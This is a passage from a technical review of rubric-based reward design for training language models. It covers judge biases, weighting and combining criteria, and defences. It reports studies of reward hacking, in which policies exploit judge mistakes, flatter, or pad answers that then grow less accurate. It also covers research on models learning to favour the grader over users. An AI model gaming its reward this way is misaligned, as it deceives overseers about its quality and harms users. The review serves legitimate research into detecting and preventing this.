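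A judge can score a criterion as yes or no, or on a scale. Chen and colleagues describe this in their survey as the difference between asking "whether" and asking "how much". Suppose a criterion requires a medical answer to name four drug interactions, and one answer names three while another names one. A strict yes-or-no verdict fails both, so the policy learns nothing from the difference, while a scale from 0 to 4 gives them different scores. For a vaguer criterion such as "clear", though, the judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and may do so inconsistently. Splitting the drug criterion into four yes-or-no questions keeps the detail without a scale, but makes the rubric longer.

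A longer rubric requires more calls if the judge checks each criterion separately. Scoring ten criteria for each of the 512 answers in one step of DeepSeek-R1's training would take 5,120 calls, compared with 512 if the judge checked all ten criteria in one call per answer. Separate calls prevent the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next.

Comparing answers side by side reduces another error, which occurs when a judge is stricter in one call than in the next. But comparing every pair in each group would take 3,840 comparisons for the same training step, or 7,680 if the judge compared each pair in both orders to offset its position bias.

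A program can check criteria such as dates or word counts without any of these errors, but someone has to write the program, and it can be too strict.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

A judge's scores for the same answer vary from run to run, as Weng and colleagues found when they repeated the scoring. Averaging n independent scores divides this random error by √n, so the 25 ratings that Viswanathan and colleagues collected for each checklist question would cut it to a fifth. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

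The order of the answers causes such errors. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, present TRACE, a method for comparing judges with software developers. They tested 13 judges on about 500 pairs of answers from each of three kinds of work: completing code as the developer types, chatting about code, and editing a highlighted passage. Developers had already chosen the better answer in each pair.

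Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge for code completion, agreed with the developer on 68.1% of the pairs for which it gave the same verdict in both answer orders. Its accuracy over all pairs was 55.6%, a figure that seems to count a changed verdict as wrong. If so, swapping the answers changed its verdict on about 18% of pairs. By the same calculation, swapping the answers changed the verdict of Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small model trained specifically as a judge, on about 70% of chat pairs.

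Developers also disagree with each other. On samples of 30 pairs, a majority of annotators agreed with the original developer 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. Perfectly matching one developer's choices is therefore an unrealistic target, especially for edits.

### Judges whose priorities differ from people's

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues first listed the ways in which the paired answers differed, such as clarity or error handling. A language model then marked which answer did better on each item. If s_i is 1 when answer B does better on item i, −1 when A does and 0 for a tie, a logistic regression estimates

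$$P(\text{B is chosen})=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,s_i\Big)$$

where β_i measures how much item i influences the choice. The researchers fitted one set of β values to the developers' choices and another to each judge's. The largest differences varied with the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Judges overvalue | Judges undervalue |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
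| Chat about code | Explanation of the code | Detail specific to the user's field, technical creativity |
| Edits to code | – | Explicitness and clarity |

In one completion task, the program had to count how many days in a row a stock price had been no higher than today's. One answer set the first day's value in a separate line, and the other handled it in the general loop. The developer chose the explicit first answer, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the shorter second one.

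Telling judges to value clarity more would help with completions and edits but could make chat worse, where judges already reward too much explanation. The correction has to depend on the task, such as through a rubric with explicit weights. Mittal and colleagues left that test to future work. Their method relies on a language model to mark the items, so the model's mistakes could distort the estimated priorities.

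Even with explicit weights, a judge's overall impression can affect its score on a single criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. A polished answer might get a high score for accuracy because it reads well. A developer can test for this by changing only the answer's tone and having the judge score its accuracy again. Mittal and colleagues' regression can't detect the effect, because it explains overall choices rather than scores on separate criteria. Scoring each criterion in its own call should reduce the halo effect but can't remove it, since the judge still reads the whole answer.

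### Training a judge to follow the rubric

A judge for task-specific rubrics must apply criteria that weren't in its training data. An ordinary reward model can't do this because training builds one standard into it. *R3* presents "rubric-agnostic" reward models, which aren't tied to one set of criteria. The developer supplies the rubric along with the answer, and the model gives a score with its reasoning. The same model can judge a legal summary for faithfulness and a story for originality. Developers can use the reasoning to spot when the model has misread a criterion, though a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the score is right.

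In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained a judge for a narrower purpose and measured how often it applied rubrics correctly. They had several leading models score answers to 18,251 questions about images, and took the median score on each criterion as correct. They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reproducing these scores in a valid format.

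The share of criteria the judge scored correctly rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. Training it only to imitate the leading models gave 94.3%, so reinforcement learning added little. The trained judge scored every criterion correctly for 87.3% of answers, which is a good result for rubrics with about three criteria each, but longer rubrics leave more room for error. At 95% accuracy per criterion, and with independent errors, a judge would score all the criteria in a 30-item rubric correctly only 21% of the time.

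### Programs for some criteria, a judge for the rest

Like Weng and colleagues, Yu and colleagues use programs to score criteria that a program can check, such as the time on a clock, and a judge to score the rest. For each checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model may report "3:40" but not "the time is correct", since that would leave the decision to the model. The programs can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. For the other criteria, the judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 with the help of a written reference.

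The extractor does not receive the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of finding the one in the answer. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because either model could use it to solve the problem and then credit an answer that never states the solution.

To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty answers in four equal groups. The table shows how often criteria received undeserved credit and the accuracy on ordinary answers.

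| Setting | Ordinary answers, accuracy (%) | No final answer (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Plausible but wrong (%) | Written to fool the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Extractor sees the correct value | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No programs | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

Accuracy on ordinary answers is nearly useless for choosing between these settings. The version without programs has the highest accuracy but is easier to fool than the full method. When answers are written to fool it, even the full method gives undeserved credit on 18% of the criteria, so a policy would still have many scoring errors to exploit.

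The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Rewarding only checkable final answers raised its average score from 73.5 to between 76.4 and 77.4. The rubric method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2, an improvement of 0.8 to 1.7 points over final-answer rewards. The rubric method also rescaled scores within each group and used gates, so these results don't show how much the more careful scoring contributed. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which probably makes all the trained scores slightly too high.

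### How a policy finds the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how scoring errors change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the same answers against the same criteria but had no influence on training.

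Before training, the weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria, measured against the panel's majority vote. The strong judge wrongly passed about 5% in each field.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to meet according to the training judge. Let N_k be 1 for such a criterion and 0 otherwise, let J_k be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let w_k be its weight. The exploitation rate is

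$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

If ten equally weighted criteria newly pass and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

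Even if a policy never changed, a judge's random errors would make some criteria appear newly met, and the panel would reject many of these. A high rejection rate is therefore weaker evidence that the policy is exploiting the judge's errors than a rate that rises during training, which suggests that the policy is learning what the judge wrongly accepts.

The reward from the weak judge kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, but the exploitation rate rose by a similar amount in medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

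A language model sorted the 53,447 mistakes by type. In 36% of them, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug but not its dose. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point. Both judges made each type of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes overall. Splitting compound criteria into single points should help with the first type, but a judge can still credit an answer for something it doesn't state.

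### Higher scores, worse answers

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse responses. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

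About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and 9% on errors or unwanted material. The policy therefore learned to write longer answers, which contained more false claims. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal on medical questions. It measured coverage by HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, and appropriateness by the physicians' consensus criteria, which it kept out of training. After rubric training, the average coverage of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model over three runs rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice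 to seek care in a long text.

The study also shows how to check for this problem before training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changes. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test changed the reward by only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could see from these numbers that the reward favored mentioning relevant items over giving good advice.

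The damage depended on the task. In a separate comparison of four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The study gives no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. A developer who tested rubric training only on stories might conclude that it was safe and then apply it to medical advice.

### Defences

The policies in these studies usually improve before they get worse, so a developer can stop training at the peak. The difficulty is finding it, since the training judge's score keeps rising. A stronger judge can find it but is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the software compares the probability of each token with and without the rubric. For an answer y to prompt x with rubric C, the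 difference is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi(y\mid x,C)\Big)$$

where π is the policy's probability and |y| is the number of tokens. The average is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, this average peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. At every training step, they drop a random subset of each rubric's criteria and score all the answers in a group on the same remaining ones. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped. But if three criteria reward the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria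 together, which worked better.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the model's progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much per token. The table gives Sonnet's scores.

| Rubric used in training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
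| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, stopping near the peak would have helped far more, since even the policy trained on the full rubric scored 67.5 at one point. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a worse late score than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers also gave a worse late score, perhaps because this concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

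Developers can also add criteria that penalize known exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues, who saw policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge and proposed criteria to penalize this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a related defence, a "failure clause" that cancels credit for a group of criteria if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. With failure clauses and grouped criteria, recommending an unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

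After training, the clauses made little difference. Appropriateness was 36.8 with them and 34.5 without them, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over the ordinary rubric's 26.0 came from changing how the criteria combined into a reward. Having the judge give one score for the whole list did about as well, at 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness only to 27.1. None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1, so adding penalties to a rubric is not enough to make it safe to optimize. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model did restore appropriateness, but only by preventing the policy from learning much.

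Other defences address gaps in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that scores on some dimensions fall while the total rises. They used overall preferences to infer dimensions missing from the rubric. Replacing criteria during training can also penalize a new exploit, but only after a person or model has detected it.

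### Varied training and reward-seeking

A policy can exploit a rubric through simple habits, such as listing more items, without modeling how it is scored. It could also learn a more general strategy, which researchers call reward-seeking, of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful answers, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one whose goal is to help the user.

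Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated following the grader's preferences from following the user's by putting the two in conflict. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents, which taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. The conflict is essential because a model that learns only that its grader likes a certain style of code might adopt that style because it assumes the user likes it too, as the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains.

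The versions came from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt did not find the effect, so the result may depend on the model or on how it was trained.

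More varied training may make a model more likely to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start, provided training was varied enough.

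A simplified calculation shows how training on varied tasks can favor reward-seeking over task-specific habits. Suppose each successful use of a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.01, and reward-seeking starts with a thousandth of the weight of an ordinary habit. Over 1,000 updates on one task, both strategies grow equally, so the habit stays 1,000 times as strong. If the 1,000 updates are instead split among 100 tasks that each need a different habit, each habit gets ten updates and grows by about 10%. Reward-seeking works on every task, so it gets all 1,000 updates and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it 19 times as strong as any one habit. The calculation assumes that what the policy learns about scoring well with one grader carries over fully to the others, which is unlikely in real training.

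Rewards that differ by task could discourage narrow exploits but encourage the policy to guess the rubric. A trick that satisfies the rubric for medical advice may earn nothing under the rubric for poems, so training reinforces such narrow exploits less. Recognizing the task and guessing its rubric, however, would help on every prompt. But a good assistant also needs to recognize what kind of request it has received and what makes a good answer to it. That ability becomes a problem only if the policy follows the rubric when it conflicts with the user's wishes.

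Neither the o3 experiment nor the framework's prediction shows that task-specific rubrics cause reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run rather than different reward schemes, and variety in prompts might matter more than variety in rubrics. A direct test would train two policies on the same prompts with the same amount of compute, one with a shared rubric and one with a rubric for each task type, and then teach both that the grader's criteria differ from what the user wants.

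## Weighting and combining the scores

A developer who combines the separate scores into one reward must decide how much each criterion counts and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they still assume that every criterion matters equally. People can set the weights, as physicians did for HealthBench, or the model that writes the criteria can assign them. A developer can also fit weights to answers whose correct ranking is clear, as OpenAI did for its rule-based rewards.

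A weight's description doesn't always match its effect. Gunjal and colleagues told their generator that a criterion is essential if its "omission invalidates the response". In their sodium bicarbonate rubric, each essential criterion is worth 1.0 of the 5.2 available points, so an answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion still scores 0.81.

Fitted weights depend on the answers in the data. If all of those answers are safe, no comparison depends on safety, and its fitted weight can be near zero. The reward would then barely penalize the policy for writing an unsafe answer. OpenAI avoided this problem by including deliberately unacceptable answers.

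Yazdani and colleagues weight criteria by how much each verdict reveals about an answer, using this model from exam statistics:

$$P(\text{answer meets criterion } j)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big)$$

Here θ is the answer's quality, b_j is the criterion's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. If a_j is 2, an answer half a point above the difficulty has a 73% chance of meeting the criterion, and an answer half a point below has a 27% chance. If a_j is 0.2, the chances are 52.5% and 47.5%, so the verdict is almost no evidence of quality. When the software uses this kind of model to estimate quality from the verdicts, it weights the criteria by their discriminations instead of by hand-set points. Yazdani and colleagues train a network to predict difficulty and discrimination from the prompt and the text of the criterion.

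The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. Good and bad cleaning advice may both omit a warning never to mix bleach with ammonia. The criterion for that warning would then have low discrimination, even though the warning could prevent a poisoning, so it needs to be treated separately.

### Weights predicted from the prompt

One fixed set of weights also has to serve every kind of request. A large weight on safety suits a question about explosives but is wasted on algebra homework. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced an early solution, the reward model ArmoRM, which predicts the weights from the prompt. It scores an answer in four steps:

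1. Rate the answer. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reads the prompt and answer, and a final layer turns its output into 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code readability.
2. Correct each rating for length.
3. Choose the weights. A small network called the gating layer takes only the model's representation of the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1.
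4. Multiply each corrected rating by its weight and add the results.

Wang and colleagues first fitted the final layer to ratings from eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each dataset covered only some of the 19 dimensions, so they left the missing ratings out of the fit. They then froze this part of the model and used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the gating layer on ten sets of preferences. The gating layer learned the weights that best predicted the preferred answers, without labels for the weights or the task types.

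The length correction is necessary because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. With only nonnegative weights, no combination of them could have removed this bias. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some of the verbosity rating from each rating r_i:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Wang and colleagues chose λ_i so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data. Suppose λ_i is 0.5 for helpfulness. A long answer rated 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity gets a corrected rating of 0.35. A shorter answer rated 0.75 and 0.40 gets 0.55, so it now ranks higher. But λ_i is the same for every prompt, whether it asks for a tax guide or a limerick. The correction removes the bias on average, but it may undercorrect for one kind of task and overcorrect for another.

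The gating layer is a soft form of task classification. It can blend the weights that suit several categories, whereas a classifier puts each prompt in one. This could help with a request for both a summary and a slogan. SaMer later extended the idea by also predicting which dimensions apply. ArmoRM can only reweight its 19 fixed dimensions. Five concern code and none concerns originality, so a poem's originality affects the score only as far as the general quality ratings reflect it.

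ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat questions and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easier chat. Wang and colleagues didn't test the same 19 ratings with fixed weights, so the gain could come from the prompt-dependent weights, the detailed ratings or the extra preference data, which included 80,000 pairs from a math dataset.

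*reward-lens* (2026), a later study of ArmoRM's internal workings, gives only indirect evidence about the model's prompt-dependent weights. In ArmoRM, the preference between two answers formed at an earlier layer on average than in a Skywork reward model, and the layer varied more from pair to pair. The study attributes this to the prompt-dependent weights, but the two models also differ in other ways.

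### One example under four rules

Suppose a user asks how to remove mold from a bathroom wall. A judge scores two answers from 0 to 1 on whether the method works (s₁), whether the explanation is clear (s₂) and whether the answer covers safety (s₃), including ventilation and the danger of mixing cleaning products. Answer A scores 1, 1 and 0. Answer B scores 0.7 on all three. The weights are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3.

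| Rule | Calculation | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.35s₁ + 0.35s₂ + 0.3s₃ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the three scores | 0 | 0.70 |
| Weighted geometric mean | s₁^0.35 × s₂^0.35 × s₃^0.3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Gate on safety | Weighted sum if s₃ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under the weighted sum, A's effective method and clear explanation make up for its missing safety advice, so the two answers tie. B ranks higher under the other three rules.

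The minimum rewards only improvement in the weakest score. If B's method became fully effective, its reward would stay at 0.70, so training would not reinforce the improvement. The minimum is also sensitive to scoring errors. Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a perfect answer gets a reward of 0 about 40% of the time. Averaging the criteria instead would give it an expected reward of 0.95.

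The geometric mean responds to every score but most strongly to low ones. With equal weights, raising one score from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8, because both scores double. However, a single zero makes the whole mean zero, so A gets the same reward as an answer that scores zero on every criterion. A developer can reduce this effect by setting a minimum score above zero. With a minimum of 0.01, A's reward is 0.25.

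Once an answer passes a gate, its scores trade off as usual, but small scoring errors near the threshold can change the reward a lot. An otherwise perfect answer gets 0.85 if its safety score is 0.50 and nothing if that score is 0.49. Gates can also remove the training signal. If only 5% of the policy's answers pass, there is a 44% chance that all 16 answers in a group fail and get the same reward. Halving the reward of failed answers, instead of setting it to zero, would preserve their order and still rank A below B.

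### Counting the same quality twice

With equal weights, B leads A by 0.70 to 0.67. Suppose the model that writes the rubric then adds "solves the user's problem" and "gets the wall clean", both paraphrases of the first criterion. A's scores become 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.80, while B's average stays at 0.70. The paraphrases have raised the weight on effectiveness from a third to three fifths, although nobody decided that it mattered more.

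Liu and colleagues note in their survey that redundant criteria also amplify noise. If three criteria all depend on whether a method works, and the judge mistakenly scores it as working, the answer gets credit three times. A policy that learns to cause this mistake is rewarded for it under all three criteria.

One remedy is to set a weight for each dimension and then divide it among that dimension's criteria. If the three versions of "the method works" share one third of the weight, the rewards return to 0.70 and 0.67. Another is to adjust the weights for overlap, which improved both policies that Shen and colleagues trained.

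ArmoRM deliberately keeps some near-duplicate ratings. For example, it has two for helpfulness because the people who rated HelpSteer and the model that rated UltraFeedback followed different instructions. Keeping both is less risky with learned weights, since the gating layer can give each rating a smaller weight. But a developer who looked at only one of the two weights would underestimate how much helpfulness counts.

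Criteria can also depend on each other without being duplicates. Chen and colleagues' survey cites work on a method called GEAR for the point that a flat weighted sum ignores prerequisites. In the mold example, an answer could earn points for stating how long to leave a product on the wall even if the product doesn't remove mold. Multiplying the timing score by the effectiveness score would fix this, but any error in the effectiveness score would then also affect the credit for timing.

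### Making addition work like "and"

Scores from separate reward models have no natural limits or shared zero, so a geometric mean doesn't apply directly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), a separate team from ArmoRM's, solved this in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* by transforming the rewards before adding them together.

They start from what the policy should learn. In training with a penalty for drifting from the original model π₀, the best possible policy gives answer y a probability proportional to

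$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$$

where u is the reward used in training and γ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose γ is 1 and the goal is to multiply each answer's original probability by its chance of being good. Then u has to be the logarithm of that chance.

They call an answer good if it would be preferred to a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of this as σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two answers' rewards. An answer that must be good in several ways has to pass every such test. If the tests are independent for a given answer, their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add:

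$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The sum is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every criterion. It ranks answers in the same order as an equally weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for the individual criteria.

In one of their examples, the first answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Adding the raw rewards, measured from the reference, gives about 4.4 for both answers (2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6). But the chance of beating the reference on both properties is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second. Training with the transformed rewards multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8.

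The transformation also gives diminishing returns. If an answer's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, the raw reward makes it ten times as likely relative to the other answer, while the transformed reward makes it only 1% more likely. This limits the damage when a reward model exaggerates small differences between good answers.

Wang and colleagues balance the scores with reference values instead of weights. A lower reference for harmlessness is easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on helpfulness. When training for harmlessness alone, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness alone, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the original model and set the reference to an estimate of the reward that only 15% of its answers would exceed.

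The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on both properties. An answer counted as a success if it beat the original model's median on both. At every distance from the original model, training with the transformed rewards produced more successes than training with the best of nine weighted sums. Near the original model, where there was little reward hacking, most of the advantage probably came from requiring both properties. Further away, avoiding reward hacking also helped. In separate runs on a single property, the transformation also reduced shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

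The log-sigmoid function needs the reference. In a test on helpfulness, applying the function without a reference did worse than using the raw reward, and subtracting the reference without applying the function made no difference.

The result is good evidence for the rule, but only for two properties and reward models of 220 million parameters. The larger model that judged success learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the reward models' biases. The independence assumption also fails when criteria paraphrase each other. Including a helpfulness test twice would square its probability, so the double-counting problem remains.

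### Qualities that only need to be good enough

Some qualities, such as completeness in a medical answer, stop being useful beyond a certain level. Constrained optimization replaces "as much as possible" with a threshold. If v₀ is the policy's average score on the main objective and v_i its average on dimension i, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; v_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i\ge\theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

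where θ_i is the threshold. The usual method turns each constraint into a weight μ_i that changes during training:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\; v_0+\sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i)$$

Suppose the clarity score has to average at least 0.8. While the policy averages 0.6, the weight on clarity keeps rising, so clearer answers get more reward. Once the average passes 0.8, the weight falls towards zero and the reward depends mostly on the main objective. The developer chooses a threshold instead of a weight, and a threshold is often easier to explain.

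Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested this by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several automatic measures of language quality and variety into a separate score, which stood in for human judgment. When they trained on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell, and they used the turning points as thresholds.

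The main objective was to stay close to the original model. Requiring both rewards to reach their thresholds worked best, and holding them there worked slightly better than letting them rise further. Both versions beat a fixed weighted sum, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to tune its weights, as many as they used to find the thresholds. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% gave worse results.

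The two rewards were correlated, which shifted the turning points. Thresholds found for both rewards together worked better than thresholds found separately. For rubrics, this suggests that a developer shouldn't set a limit on completeness without checking how it affects other criteria, such as length. But the experiment had only two rewards, and finding the thresholds requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which open-ended tasks lack.

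The method also has a theoretical weakness, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. The standard convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies over training, not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for the same kind of setup, with one main objective and minimum levels for the others.

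These thresholds apply to the average score across answers, whereas a gate applies to each answer. If safe answers score 1 and dangerous ones score 0, a policy can meet a threshold of 0.95 while giving dangerous advice in 5% of its answers. An average threshold suits criteria such as clarity or friendliness, where an occasional lapse does little harm.

### Rubicon's combination of rules

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combined several of these ideas in Rubicon, a training system from Ant Group and Zhejiang University with more than 10,000 rubrics. It starts from a weighted sum and adds four rules:

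- A veto cancels the whole reward if the answer fails a critical dimension.
- Diminishing returns make further improvement in an already strong dimension worth less.
- Interaction terms adjust the reward when two criteria reinforce or undermine each other.
- A final adjustment enlarges the differences between high-scoring answers.

Huang and colleagues describe these rules in words, without formulas, and don't test them separately. A simple version of diminishing returns could ignore any increase in a dimension's score above 0.8. An interaction term could add a bonus proportional to the product of two scores, so that warmth adds more to the total when the advice is also useful.

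The last rule enlarges differences among good answers, while the log-sigmoid transformation shrinks them, and each makes sense under different conditions. Enlarging the differences gives the policy a clearer signal if the judge can tell excellent answers from merely good ones, an ability that *Chasing the Tail* emphasizes. Otherwise, it enlarges the judge's mistakes.

The veto is the best documented of the four. In early training runs, the policy learned to exploit some of the criteria. Huang and colleagues examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and found recurring tricks. Their published rubric covers two of these tricks, opening with praise for the user's question and praising the answer itself. In later training, any answer that did either got a reward of 0. The researchers report that this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures.

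The veto can also penalize good answers, because it flags any first sentence that praises the user's question. If a user asks whether "Why did the last person leave?" is a good question for a job interview, an answer that begins "Yes, it's a good question" could lose its whole reward for answering directly. The paper describes the check as a deterministic filter, but the printed version is a set of instructions for a language model, which can make mistakes.

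Huang and colleagues also found that training on one kind of task can lower scores on another, which they call the seesaw effect. Training only on creativity and empathy tasks lowered the score on IFEval by 5.9 points and on Collie, a test of writing under constraints, by 6.0. Training only on instruction-following tasks lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2. A better formula for combining the scores of one answer may not solve this, because the conflict is between what the policy learns from different prompts.

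They therefore trained in two stages. The first used program checks and fixed rubrics to teach instruction-following. The second added creative and social tasks, with reference answers and rubrics for individual prompts. Before each stage, they removed prompts on which the model scored very high or very low. The table compares the result with the original model and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Rubicon | DeepSeek-V3 |
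|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3 | 77.82 | 81.89 | 80.10 |
| WritingBench | 75.65 | 80.11 | 74.08 |
| Judgemark v2 (judging writing) | 56.20 | 69.20 | 61.30 |
| EQ-Bench3 | 73.35 | 79.55 | 75.60 |
| IFEval | 83.55 | 81.70 | 81.89 |
| Collie | 35.77 | 40.27 | 42.69 |
| IFScale (many instructions at once) | 54.68 | 60.79 | 60.92 |
| Average | 65.29 | 70.50 | 68.08 |

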